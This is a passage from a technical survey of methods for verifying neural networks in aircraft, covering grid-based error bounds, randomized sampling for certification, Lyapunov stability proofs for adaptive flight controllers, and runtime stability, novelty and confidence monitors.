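D is the largest average distance from a point in the cell to the cell's corners. In one dimension it is half the spacing, so the limits are 0.51 ± 2 × 0.05. Engineers repeat the calculation for every cell and take the lowest and highest limits. These limits hold for every input in the tested range, including those nobody tried. The software clips inputs outside the range to the nearest edge, as it would for a table.

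The limits are often loose because K is calculated as if every neuron were at its steepest and all of them pushed the output in the same direction. For a network with five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and K again equal to 2, using 20 intervals per axis makes D about 0.076 and the margin about ±0.15. Reducing the margin to ±0.01 would take about 305 intervals per axis, or 2.7 trillion grid points. Zakrzewski therefore suggested calculating a smaller constant for each cell, since many neurons will be on a flatter part of their curve within a given cell.

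A sharper method is available for the error, the difference between the network and the table. It uses the slope of the error at each corner, together with a Lipschitz constant for the slope itself, which limits how sharply the error can bend. Suppose the table's entries at the same two points are 0.497 and 0.515, so the errors are 0.003 and 0.005. The slope of the error at both corners is 0.02, and the slope can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. The highest possible error in the cell is then:

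0.004 + 0.02 × 0.05 + ½ × 4 × 0.005 = 0.015

The first term is the mean error at the corners, the second allows for the slope, and the third allows for bending. The final factor, 0.005, is half the square of the spacing, so halving the spacing cuts the bending term to a quarter. The grid must include all of the table's grid points, because the interpolated function can have a kink wherever two table cells meet. Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, presented the method as a way to check that overtraining had not caused undesirable behaviour in a network.

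### From tables to sensors and flight control

A network that reads sensors is harder to check than one that replaces a table, because the sensors are noisy and their readings depend on one another. In *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator*, Zakrzewski (2002) reduced the sensor problem to the table problem. In the fuel example from the patent, five quantities describe the state of a tank: two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel's temperature and the size of the acceleration. A simulation converts each state into sensor readings, and the network converts those readings into an estimate. Engineers can treat these two steps as one function and lay the grid over the five state quantities, however many sensors there are. Noise adds at most K times its own size to the error, so if K is 2 and the combined noise never exceeds 0.01, it adds at most 0.02.

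These limits are only as reliable as the simulation. Zakrzewski acknowledges that if the model of the tank is wrong, the network trained on it will be wrong too, and says the model and sensors may also need certification. A grid test, for example, would not have exposed the wrong nozzle data behind the F-15's derivative network.

The grid method also applies to a controller in which a fixed network replaces a table. The subnetworks in the F-15 took three to five inputs each, few enough for a fairly fine grid. In *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002) extended the Lipschitz bounds to multilayer networks built from polynomials, which were intended to replace tables in flight control. Their methods formed the basis of a software tool that the FAA was then qualifying. Such a tool can guarantee that the numbers a controller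 uses are accurate, but not that the closed loop is stable. It also needs a table or formula to compare the network against. Zakrzewski later observed that engineers may choose a network for a control task because they do not know the right output for each input.

### How quickly the grid grows

If the range of each of n inputs is divided into N intervals, the grid has (N + 1)ⁿ points. With 20 intervals, that is 4.08 × 10⁶ points for five inputs, 1.67 × 10¹³ for ten and 2.78 × 10²⁶ for twenty. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, assumed a 2 GHz computer that could evaluate the network and its reference 20 million times a second. At that speed, checking every point takes a fifth of a second for five inputs, just under 10 days for ten, and more than 400 billion years for twenty.

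Twenty inputs was a realistic number even for fuel gauging. Fuel sloshes when an aircraft manoeuvres, so the readings at one instant may not determine how much fuel there is. Rabelo and colleagues therefore gave their network past readings as well as current ones. With four probes, adding one past reading from each makes eight inputs, and testing a grid over them takes about half an hour, but adding three from each makes sixteen inputs, and a grid with the same spacing takes more than two million years. Solver-based programs can now bound the outputs of many networks without visiting every cell of a grid, but engineers in 2004 had to find other methods.

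### Drawing points at random

Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, asked instead how likely a randomly chosen input was to produce an unacceptable error. Call this probability p. Engineers draw M inputs independently, compare the network with its reference at each one, and use the fraction that fail as an estimate of p. They want to avoid an estimate that is much too low. According to the Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability, the chance that the estimate falls short of p by more than ε is at most:

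exp(−2Mε²)

To keep this chance below a chosen value δ, they need:

M ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

The formula does not include the number of inputs, so a network with 200 inputs needs no more samples than one with two, although each evaluation will take longer. However, M grows with the inverse square of ε, so making ε ten times smaller multiplies M by 100.

Zakrzewski's improvement came from the fact that engineers will reject a network if any sample fails. They only need to interpret a test with no failures at all. If the true failure probability is p, the chance that M independent samples all pass is (1 − p)ᴹ. When p is ε or more, this chance is at most (1 − ε)ᴹ. Requiring it to be no larger than δ gives:

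M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε), or approximately ln(1/δ) / ε

Suppose engineers want to rule out a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, with no more than a 1 percent chance of passing a network that bad. The general formula requires about 2.3 million samples, and the zero-failure formula requires 4,603. The general formula requires far more because it has to cover every possible result, including networks that fail about half the time, for which the estimate varies most.

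The table gives the samples needed when ε and δ are equal. The times assume one microsecond per sample, which Zakrzewski considered rather optimistic for a typical application.

| ε and δ | General formula | Time | Zero failures observed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.45 × 10⁶ | 3.5 seconds | 6,905 | 0.007 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.91 × 10¹² | 80 days | 1.38 × 10⁷ | 14 seconds |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.04 × 10¹⁹ | 330,000 years | 2.07 × 10¹⁰ | 5.8 hours |

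High confidence is cheap in both formulas. Changing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ only doubles the number of samples.

If a sample fails, Zakrzewski suggests widening the error limit to include the largest error seen so far. A statistical bound still holds for a single limit on the size of the error. The chance that more than a fraction ε of all inputs would give an error larger than the largest error from M random inputs is at most (1 − ε)ᴹ. But engineers must then validate the wider limit by showing that the aircraft can tolerate it, which they cannot do by sampling.

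### A probability for the network itself

δ is the probability that a bad network would pass, not the probability that the network is bad. To estimate how likely this particular network is to fail, engineers need a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumption about p, called the prior, and updates it using the test results. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) had already published formulas for doing this with ordinary software in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*.

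Zakrzewski's simplest prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After M samples without a failure, the probability density of p becomes:

(M + 1)(1 − p)ᴹ

The mean of this distribution is 1/(M + 2), which is the probability that the next random input will fail. After 13.8 million samples without a failure, this probability is about 7 × 10⁻⁸. The probability that p exceeds ε is (1 − ε)ᴹ⁺¹, so the number of samples needed is almost the same as in the zero-failure formula.

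This prior looks pessimistic because it makes a 95 percent failure rate as plausible as a 5 percent one. Zakrzewski also considered priors that rule out any p above some limit α. They always give a lower estimate, but the difference is negligible unless α is tiny. After 13.8 million clean samples, excluding everything above 1 percent barely changes the estimate, because the test has already made such values very unlikely. Setting α too low is more dangerous. If the true p is above α, no amount of evidence can raise the estimate that far, because the prior gives those values zero probability.

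### Where a clean sample can mislead

The random method needs no more samples for twenty inputs than for five, but with more inputs the same ε allows much wider failure regions. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1 and engineers have shown that p is below 10⁻⁶. A cube-shaped failure region could then cover at most about 6 percent of each input's range with five inputs, 25 percent with ten, and 50 percent with twenty. The grid method avoids this problem because its limits cover every point.

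The result also depends on how the engineers choose the random points. Zakrzewski's basic procedure samples uniformly from a box that contains the allowed inputs. A cruise condition in which each of five inputs stays within a band 2.5 percent as wide as its full range would fill about one part in 100 million of the box. A uniform test with 13.8 million samples would miss it 87 percent of the time, yet an aircraft might spend hours in that condition on every flight. Much of the box may also be physically impossible, because quantities such as speed, altitude and air pressure vary together. The talk *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* makes the same criticism of boxes in later verification work and proposes using the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every data point.

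Zakrzewski answered that if engineers know how often the aircraft visits each condition, they should sample in those proportions. Every formula remains valid, and p is then the probability of failure in actual operation. He added that any statistical reliability calculation for aircraft certification needs a similar assumption, so the random method should not be held to a higher standard.

This reply is fair for a fuel gauge on an aircraft whose use engineers know well, but it works less well for a controller meant to handle damage. If an emergency accounts for one millionth of flight time, a realistic sample of 13.8 million points will contain only about 14 from that emergency, too few to show that the controller handles it reliably. Engineers can test emergencies separately, but then they need to know how likely each one is and what it would do to the aircraft.

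Zakrzewski also expected regulators to resist statistical evidence for software, and offered three arguments for accepting it. The first was that aerospace engineers already use random simulations to check complex numerical algorithms. The second was that the model behind the reference values is itself uncertain, so a further 10⁻⁹ chance of error would add to an existing uncertainty rather than introduce a new kind. The third was that an occasional wrong output from a network could be treated like noise from a sensor or a circuit board. This comparison with hardware is the weakest argument. Sensors wear out or fail at different times, so a second sensor offers some protection, but every copy of a fixed network across the fleet gives the same wrong output whenever the same input occurs.

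### From one output to an hour of flight

A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour is stricter than a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per sample if the network runs many times an hour. Zakrzewski gives the example of a network that runs 10 times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If any single failure matters, the failure probability per run must be no more than about 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁴. With δ at 10⁻⁹, the zero-failure formula then requires about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ samples. At one microsecond per sample, one processor would take 24 years to test them, compared with 5.8 hours for the per-sample limit.

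However, filters in the aircraft may remove an isolated wrong value. If the system fails only when three outputs in a row are wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability of failure is p³, so a p of about 3.03 × 10⁻⁵ is low enough. The test then needs only about 680,000 samples and takes less than a second.

The assumption of independence makes the test about a billion times shorter, but it is almost certainly false. The aircraft's speed and attitude hardly change in the fraction of a second that three outputs cover, so if the first input falls in a failure region, the next two probably will too. Zakrzewski acknowledges this and says engineers would have to model how successive inputs depend on one another.

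Butler and Finelli had also converted failures per input to failures per hour when they argued against measuring the reliability of critical software. They calculated that a flight system handling 10 inputs a second would need more than a million years of real-time testing to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over 10 hours. They accepted that much faster tests would change the result, but noted that real-time systems rarely allow them, partly because someone has to determine whether each answer is right. A network that copies a look-up table is an unusually favourable case because a computer can evaluate it in about a microsecond and check the answer at once.

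### When each sample is a flight

A controller loses most of that advantage. Its outputs move the aircraft, which changes the controller's later inputs, so independent random inputs no longer represent the ones it will receive. Zakrzewski proposed simulating the controller and aircraft together. Engineers would specify the probabilities of events such as gusts and pilot commands, and the simulation would generate the resulting inputs. Each complete run would count as one sample.

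Judging whole runs solves the problem of the missing reference, because engineers need to know only whether each run was acceptable, for example whether the aircraft stayed within its limits, and not the correct surface position at every instant. The zero-failure formula applies to runs as it does to single outputs, and applying it to runs gives information about the closed loop that checking outputs cannot.

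With ε and δ at 10⁻⁹, engineers need 2.07 × 10¹⁰ successful runs. If each lasts 10 seconds and the simulator works in real time, testing takes about 6,600 years. This limits only the probability of failure per 10-second run. To show a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, they would need about 2.4 million years, which agrees with Butler and Finelli's conclusion. With ε and δ at 10⁻⁶ per run, testing takes 4.4 years, which a few hundred computers could complete in a week.

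Faster simulators and more computers can shorten these times. If 1,000 computers each ran 100 times faster than real time, they would complete the 6,600 years of runs in 24 days. The main doubt would then be the accuracy of the simulation. A test with no failures would show that failures are rarer than one in a billion in the simulator, but nobody could claim to know the aircraft's aerodynamics or the frequency of severe gusts nearly that accurately.

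Zakrzewski suggested that one very long simulation might sometimes replace many separate ones. But consecutive moments in a flight resemble each other, so a long run contains fewer independent samples than its length implies, and engineers would have to estimate how many fewer.

Researchers at Honeywell applied statistical testing to a real flight controller, though it did not use a neural network. Binns's *A Statistical Approach to V&V for Embedded Systems* describes a small ducted-fan drone whose controller repeats a calculation until it converges on suitable control settings. If this takes too many repetitions, the controller misses its deadline. Binns wanted to find which combinations of speed and rotation rate needed no more than two repetitions.

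Because this method uses the test data to choose the region, the sample-size formula has to allow for every region it might have chosen. With 34,000 samples and simple shapes, Binns obtained about 96 percent confidence that the measured rate of wrongly included points was within 5 percentage points of the true rate. More flexible shapes could fit the data better, but 34,000 samples then gave no confidence, and a similar level of confidence required 82,000. Binns also warned that the theory concerns averages and may not suit worst cases, and that real test samples are rarely independent. A margin of 5 percentage points may help engineers map a drone's flight envelope, but it is 50 million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

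Later NASA projects directed their simulations towards likely failures instead of drawing every run at random. This finds faults with far fewer runs, but these simple formulas no longer give a failure probability when no run fails.

### Statistical certification in 2025 and 2026

The idea of certifying a network by sampling has returned, now for AI regulation in general. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) point out that laws such as the EU AI Act require developers to show that high-risk systems are robust, but don't specify an acceptable failure rate. Under their proposal, a regulator first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then uses statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA to show that the system meets the limit.

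RoMA starts with one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly disturbed copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. It then tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they do not, it transforms them and tests again. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would cross a chosen threshold. The companion tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs from one category and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, which leads to the same sample-size formula as Zakrzewski's general bound.

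RoMA uses the fitted curve to estimate the probability of failures that never occurred in the sample. Zakrzewski's zero-failure test doesn't assume that the network's outputs follow such a curve, but it needs more samples. When the probability is very small, RoMA's estimate depends almost entirely on this assumption. On a normal curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the average, whereas a thousand samples rarely include anything beyond four. The scores can therefore pass the test for normality even though the sample contains no data from the part of the curve where such rare failures would lie.

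Levy and Perl report encouraging tests that Levy, Ashrov and Katz published in 2025. On small networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of exact values. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test of a language model with random spelling errors, the scores were not normally distributed, yet the estimates of 94.44 and 93.94 percent were close to the true values of 94.61 and 93.84 percent. These estimates are accurate enough to compare systems or find weak ones. But an error of 0.1 percentage points is a million times larger than 10⁻⁹, so the tests provide little support for certification at aviation's strictest level.

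Levy and Perl nevertheless use 10⁻⁹ per operational hour in their main example, a car's automatic emergency braking system, and say that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the necessary sample size in advance. At 99 percent confidence, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take 73,000 years at one microsecond each. The zero-failure formula would require only 4.6 × 10⁹ samples, but it applies to pass-or-fail results, whereas gRoMA averages estimated probabilities. The new framework therefore relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which Zakrzewski found a way to avoid in 2004.

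The example handles different conditions better than the earlier work did. It divides the allowed risk among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, and weights each by how often the car will encounter it, so engineers can test a rare condition thoroughly without waiting for it to turn up in a random sample. The conversion to hours is less convincing. Electronic noise is always present and has a weight of 1, so the example compares a failure probability per image with a limit per hour, although a camera takes many images every second.

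The braking example describes the procedure but gives no measured failure rate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic failure region, that the certificate is no longer valid if real conditions differ from the tested ones, and that industry has not widely adopted the tools. They also found that no major jurisdiction had yet set the failure rates their first stage depends on.

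## Stability proofs and confidence monitors for networks that learn in flight, 2003 to 2007

Zakrzewski's tests assume that the function being sampled stays the same, but an online-learning network's function changes as it learns. From 2003 to 2007, researchers at West Virginia University and NASA Ames instead tried to prove that the learning process is stable, and they built monitors that run beside the network and warn when its output is unreliable. The proofs use a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892.

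### Lyapunov's method

A pendulum with a little friction in its pivot loses energy as it swings. It can never swing higher than it started, and it eventually hangs still. An engineer can conclude this without calculating the motion, because it is enough to know that the energy never rises. Lyapunov extended the argument to systems that have no obvious energy. The engineer looks for a function V of the system's state that behaves as energy does in the pendulum. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, give the conditions:

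- V is zero at the resting state.
- V is positive at every other state in the region.
- V never increases as the system moves.

If such a function exists, the system is stable, meaning a motion that starts near the resting state stays near it. If V always decreases except at the resting state, the system also approaches that state and is called asymptotically stable. It is globally asymptotically stable if it approaches the resting state from every starting point.

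The difficulty is finding the Lyapunov function V. Jacklin describes the search as historically trial and error, although programs can now look for suitable polynomials automatically. Later researchers also used solvers to check Lyapunov functions for trained networks.

### A proof for one unknown number

Suppose x is an unwanted motion of the aircraft, such as a roll rate that should be zero, and u is the control:

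x′ = ax + u

Here x′ is the rate of change of x, and a is a constant that the designer does not know. If a is positive, the unwanted motion grows by itself. The controller opposes it with u = −kx, and a learning rule raises the gain k for as long as x is not zero:

k′ = γx²

The adaptation gain γ sets the speed of learning. To prove that this works, let k* = a + m, where m is any positive number, and choose:

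V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

The controller never uses k*, which appears only in the proof. The rate of change of V is:

V′ = xx′ + (k − k*)k′/γ = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x² = −mx²

The unknown a cancels, which is why the designer chose this learning rule. V never increases, so x and k stay within limits. V falls at the rate mx² and cannot go below zero, so x² has a finite total over time. Since x cannot change arbitrarily fast, it must approach zero.

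The proof cannot show that k reaches k*, because m can be any positive number. In this example the final gain can be calculated exactly, because γx² + (k − a)² stays constant. The table gives three cases with a = 1 per second and a starting gain of zero.

| γ | Starting x | Largest x | Time of largest x | Final k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.0 seconds | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.6 seconds | 2.41 |
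| 100 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.6 seconds | 2.41 |

All three cases satisfy the proof, yet in the first the unwanted motion grows tenfold before the controller brings it under control. The final gain depends on the starting conditions as well as on the aircraft, which complicates testing. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues point out in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that an adaptive controller may have to restart in flight, when nobody can choose the starting conditions.

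### Noise, drift and persistent excitation

The proof assumes that the controller measures x perfectly. A real sensor reports y = x + n, where n is noise, so the learning rule becomes k′ = γy². Because y² is never negative, the gain k can only grow, and noise keeps raising it even when the aircraft is flying perfectly.

Suppose γ is 100 and the noise has a typical size of 0.01 and varies too quickly for the aircraft to follow. The gain k then rises by about 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 per second. A real control loop also has a delay between measuring the motion and moving the surface. With a delay of 0.05 seconds, this loop becomes unstable when k exceeds about 31. Starting from 2.4, k reaches that limit within 47 minutes, even if the aircraft is undamaged and the software has no fault.

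Engineers call this parameter drift. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) gives an example in which the disturbance and the control command both stay bounded while the adaptive parameter grows without bound. A jammed control surface can also cause drift, because its steady push on the aircraft keeps x from settling exactly at zero.

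One remedy is a damping term like the one in the F-15's second neural controller:

k′ = γx² − λk

The gain now falls when there is nothing to correct, but it falls until it no longer holds the aircraft steady, and x then grows and pushes it back up. The two effects balance at k = a, where x is √(λa/γ) instead of zero. With λ = 0.1, a = 1 and γ = 100, the remaining deviation is about 0.03. Another remedy, projection, caps k at a fixed limit, but the designer must know how large a gain the worst damage could require. Nguyen notes that both kinds of remedy make the aircraft follow commands less closely, and that stability can still be a problem if the aircraft's dynamics change substantially.

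Drift is closely related to a shortage of information. To learn several unknown numbers, a network needs inputs that vary enough to separate their effects. If two surfaces always move together, the network can learn only their combined effect. Persistent excitation is the requirement that the inputs keep varying in every relevant direction during every period of some fixed length. Jacklin gives the example of a neuron with six weights, which needs at least six independent sets of inputs to determine them. Two accelerometers on the same wing may not supply two independent inputs, because they measure nearly the same motion.

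Good control removes the variation that learning depends on. Once the aircraft follows its commands well, the control inputs hardly change, and most of the remaining variation in the measurements is noise. Jacklin and colleagues explain that a program estimating the effect of the controls then compares tiny control movements with unrelated noise, so its estimates gradually tend towards zero, as if the controls had no effect.

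Engineers can add small deliberate movements to the controls, or stop the learning when the error is small. The movements improve learning but disturb steady flight. Stopping the learning avoids this disturbance, but the proof above does not apply to a controller that keeps turning its learning rule on and off. Jacklin and colleagues consider both methods very hard to verify analytically.

### Proofs for flight controllers, and Jacklin's objections

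The proof for the inversion controller described earlier has the same structure, with an unknown error, ε, in place of the unknown a, and many network weights in place of k. V combines the tracking error with the error in the weights, and the designer picks a learning rule that cancels the unknown terms in V′. In *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities*, Rysdyk and Calise (2005) derive learning rules this way for linear and nonlinear networks, and show that these rules keep the system's errors bounded.

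Bounded is a weaker result than zero. A network cannot match ε exactly, so some disturbance remains. If its size is at most D, the small example gives:

V′ ≤ −mx² + D|x|

V is certain to fall only while |x| is greater than D/m. When x is closer to zero, V can rise and the gain can drift, so a practical proof must also include damping or a limit on the weights.

Jacklin doubted that proofs of this kind could support certification. The standard calculation for a fixed linear system, x′ = Ax, uses V = xᵀPx and solves AᵀP + PA = −Q for P, where the engineer chooses the matrix Q. The engineer must know A for every flight condition of interest. Jacklin argued that if damage changes A, the proof no longer establishes anything about stability.

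Jacklin is right that damage can invalidate a proof, but the objection is too strong for adaptive controllers. The proof for the small example holds for every constant value of a, so the designer needs to know the form of the equation but not the value of a that the damage produces. The proof fails if the damage changes that form. For example, if damage reverses the effect of the control, so that x′ = ax − u, then x′ = (a + k)x. Each increase in k now makes the motion grow faster, which raises k further, and the learning rule that guaranteed stability drives the aircraft out of control. The equation also omits delays, bending of the structure and limits on the movement of the control surfaces.

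Jacklin also objects that a Lyapunov proof guarantees only eventual stability and sets no limit on how long learning takes. A controller that needs a minute to learn is useless if the pilot has five seconds. Jacklin and colleagues add that the theory does not give the final limit on the error or the time needed to reach it. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, makes the more careful claim that engineers cannot calculate the largest learning error without including the detailed dynamics of the real system.

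The small example supports the more careful version. Its largest possible deviation is:

√(x₀² + (k₀ − a)²/γ)

where x₀ and k₀ are the starting values. If engineers can show that a always lies between 0 and 2, then with γ = 100, x₀ = 0.1 and k₀ = 0, the deviation never exceeds 0.22. The Lyapunov function can thus limit the transient, provided that someone can first limit the damage.

A higher adaptation gain reduces this limit, but it also amplifies noise and makes the loop less tolerant of delay. Jacklin reports that engineers have had to find acceptable gains by trial and error in simulation. Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan addressed this conflict in 2006 with L1 adaptive control, which estimates the unknown disturbance very quickly but passes the resulting command through a low-pass filter to remove fast oscillations before they reach the actuators. Their analysis gives a limit on how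 far the aircraft's behaviour can depart from its behaviour under an ideal version of the controller, both during the transient and afterwards. The limit shrinks as the estimation gets faster. This directly answers the objection about transients, but engineers still have to assume a range for the unknown quantities, and the controller cannot cancel disturbances at frequencies above the filter's cut-off.

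R. Matthew Kretchmar's dissertation at Colorado State University (Kretchmar, 2000) took a different approach. It treated the network's nonlinear and changing parts as an uncertainty within known limits, and used robust control theory, which designs for a whole range of possible systems, to guarantee stability. The guarantee holds while the controller's weights are changing, so it does not depend on the learning reaching any particular answer. However, learning may only explore weights for which the guarantee holds.

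Two of Jacklin's objections remain harder to answer. A Lyapunov proof shows that a system is stable but not how close it is to instability, whereas engineers can calculate that margin for a conventional controller. Ten years later, Nguyen still listed this as an unsolved problem. Jacklin also feared that few certification officials would be able to follow the proofs, and so might discount them. Part of the answer may be to test the learning rule separately, as Jacklin suggests, on artificial aircraft models for which engineers know the correct weights. Such tests would show officials that the rule finds those weights, though they would not prove that it works on a damaged aircraft.

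### Stability of the dynamic cell structure

At West Virginia University, Sampath Yerramalla, Edgar Fuller, Bojan Cukic and colleagues applied Lyapunov's method to the DCS, the self-organising network in the first IFCS design. They studied whether the network's nodes and links stabilise as it learns, rather than how the aircraft moves.

The rule that moves the nodes shows why they might converge. With one fixed input v and one node at w, each update reduces the distance between them by a fraction ε. If V is the square of this distance and ε is 0.1, each update multiplies V by 0.81, so V approaches zero. The full proof is harder because a DCS has many nodes, and its links can appear and disappear. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, proves that learning converges within a limited time for the DCS, the sigma-pi network used in the second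 IFCS design, and a simple linear network called Adaline.

The proofs assume that the data do not change, which for a DCS means a fixed set of flight conditions and derivative errors. In flight, the conditions change continuously, and a failure changes the derivative errors abruptly. If the input in the example above moves by 0.001 Mach between updates, the node follows about 0.01 Mach behind it. After a sudden jump, V rises at once, so it is no longer a Lyapunov function in the strict sense.

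The group therefore turned the proof into a monitor. Liu and colleagues define four "Lyapunov-like" functions that compare distances within the network with distances in the training data. The functions respond to different parts of the learning process, such as moving nodes and forming links. A program calculates all four after each update. Low values mean the network represents its recent data well, and a sudden rise means the data have changed faster than the network could learn.

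They tested the monitor on two runs of an F-15 simulator. Each run lasted about 10 seconds and produced 200 frames of data, with a failure at frame 100. In one run, the left stabilator locked at 3 degrees. In the other, the right aileron lost half its surface. The four functions had no large peaks before the stabilator failure, and at least one rose sharply at each failure. They returned to near zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds, after the stabilator failure, but took longer after the aileron damage, which was more severe.

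The monitor therefore detected both failures and tracked the network's recovery. But the falling values show only that the network had fitted the new data. They would also fall if parameter identification supplied wrong derivatives, because the DCS would learn those too. *Stability Monitoring and Analysis of Learning in Adaptive Systems*, by Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, accordingly presents stability as a heuristic measure of reliability, not as proof of it.

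Two failures are also too few to show how often the monitor would miss a problem or raise a false alarm. Yerramalla's dissertation examines the trade-off between these errors with receiver operating characteristic curves, which plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold changes. It also develops a method for predicting how many learning cycles the network will need to recover from a disturbance of a given size. In the one-node example, the distance falls to 1 percent of its starting value after 44 updates. Such a prediction could partly answer Jacklin's objection about learning time, since a pilot or backup system could compare it with the time available.

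### Detecting unfamiliar data

The stability monitor reacts after new data have entered the network. Yan Liu, Cukic and colleagues added a novelty detector, which checks the data before they reach the network and flags anything unlike normal flight. They could not train it on examples of every failure, so they used support vector data description (SVDD), a method that needs only normal examples.

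SVDD looks for the smallest sphere that contains the normal data. The centre is a weighted average of the data points, and only the points on the boundary have weights above zero. A sphere would be a poor description of most flight data, so the method replaces ordinary distance with a measure of similarity between points:

K(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/s²)

The value is 1 for identical points and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by the width s. With this measure, a sphere in the transformed space can correspond to a curved or even divided region of the original data. A new point z is normal if:

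1 − 2Σ αᵢK(z, xᵢ) + Σ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ R²

Here xᵢ are the normal points, αᵢ their weights, and R the radius of the sphere.

For example, suppose there are two normal points, at 0 and 1. By symmetry, each has a weight of one half. With s = 1, R² is 0.32. The left-hand side is 0.13 for a new point at 0.5, which the detector accepts, and 1.30 for a point at 2, which it rejects. If s is 0.2, R² becomes 0.50, but the left-hand side for the point at 0.5 rises to 1.50, so the detector rejects it even though it lies halfway between two normal points. Engineers therefore have to choose the width carefully, and Liu and colleagues say that the thresholds need sufficient testing for each kind of data. A more recent survey, *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine*, still lists sensitivity to such settings among the method's unsolved problems, along with the amount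 of computation it needs and its difficulty with changing data.

Liu and colleagues built the description of normal flight from 800 data points, recorded during 40 seconds of simulation, and applied it to the same two failures. In both cases the detector gave its highest novelty scores after frame 100. The data from the damaged aileron lay further outside the boundary than those from the locked stabilator, so the score also reflected the severity of the failure. However, 40 seconds covers very little of normal flight, and a detector with no examples of landing could flag every landing as a failure.

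Running the detector in flight also required a faster algorithm. In *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, Liu (2005) divides the data into parts, solves each part and combines the results. This reduces the growth in computing time from n³ to n^1.5 log n, where n is the number of data points. For 800 points, ignoring constant factors, the number of steps falls from 512 million to roughly 200,000.

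Using the detector as a filter had a more basic problem. The DCS is meant to learn from failures, and data from a failure are novel, so a filter that blocked all novel data would block the data the network needed. Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, distinguish failures from brief disturbances by how novel the data are and how long the novelty lasts. The filter blocks a short burst of sensor noise and lets a lasting change through, but this delays the correction when the aircraft most needs it.

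They also found that the stability monitor works when the network learns from one new data point in each control cycle, but not when the software collects data in a buffer and trains on the whole batch. Its designers had made it sensitive to rapid changes from one cycle to the next. For batch learning, the group instead used a validity index, which attaches a measure of trust to each output. According to Liu's dissertation, the index identified regions where the DCS had few data or had not learned enough. This would help engineers spot poorly trained nodes like those that Hageman and colleagues encountered.

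### The confidence tool's error bar

Pramod Gupta and Johann Schumann at NASA Ames developed a similar measure for the networks in the second IFCS design. Their confidence tool calculates an error bar around the network's output while the network is learning. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues explain that it treats the weights as uncertain and works out how that uncertainty affects the output.

The standard derivation starts with Bayes' rule. Suppose the network has seen inputs xₙ with desired outputs tₙ, and the errors in those outputs are normally distributed with variance 1/β. Before any data arrive, assume that each weight is normally distributed around zero with variance 1/α. Given the data, the probability density of the weights w, called the posterior, is proportional to exp(−S), where:

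S(w) = (β/2) Σ(tₙ − y(xₙ, w))² + (α/2) Σwᵢ²

The first sum penalises weights that fit the data badly, and the second penalises large weights. The most probable weights, ŵ, are those that make S smallest. Near them, S is approximately a quadratic bowl:

S(w) ≈ S(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀA(w − ŵ)

A is the matrix of second derivatives of S, the same kind of matrix that Schumann had used to diagnose training problems. The posterior is therefore approximately normal, with covariance A⁻¹. The more steeply S curves around its minimum, the more closely the data determine the weights, because fewer other weights fit almost equally well.

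The next step converts uncertainty in the weights into uncertainty in the output. For small changes in the weights, the output changes along a straight line:

y(x, w) ≈ y(x, ŵ) + gᵀ(w − ŵ)

where g contains the slope of the output with respect to each weight. Rivals and Personnaz use the same approximation to construct confidence intervals for networks, and also to detect overfitting. Adding the noise to the uncertainty from the weights gives the variance of the output:

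σ² = 1/β + gᵀA⁻¹g

About 95 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the error bar is y ± 1.96σ.

Suppose a network has a single weight, y = wx, with α = 1 and β = 100, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.1. After ten examples, all at x = 0.5, A is 1 + 100 × 10 × 0.25 = 251. The error bar is ±0.21 at x = 0.5 and ±0.42 at x = 3, where the network has seen no data. With several weights, the error bar also widens for any combination of inputs that the data have not covered. It can therefore reveal a lack of persistent excitation even when the tracking error is small.

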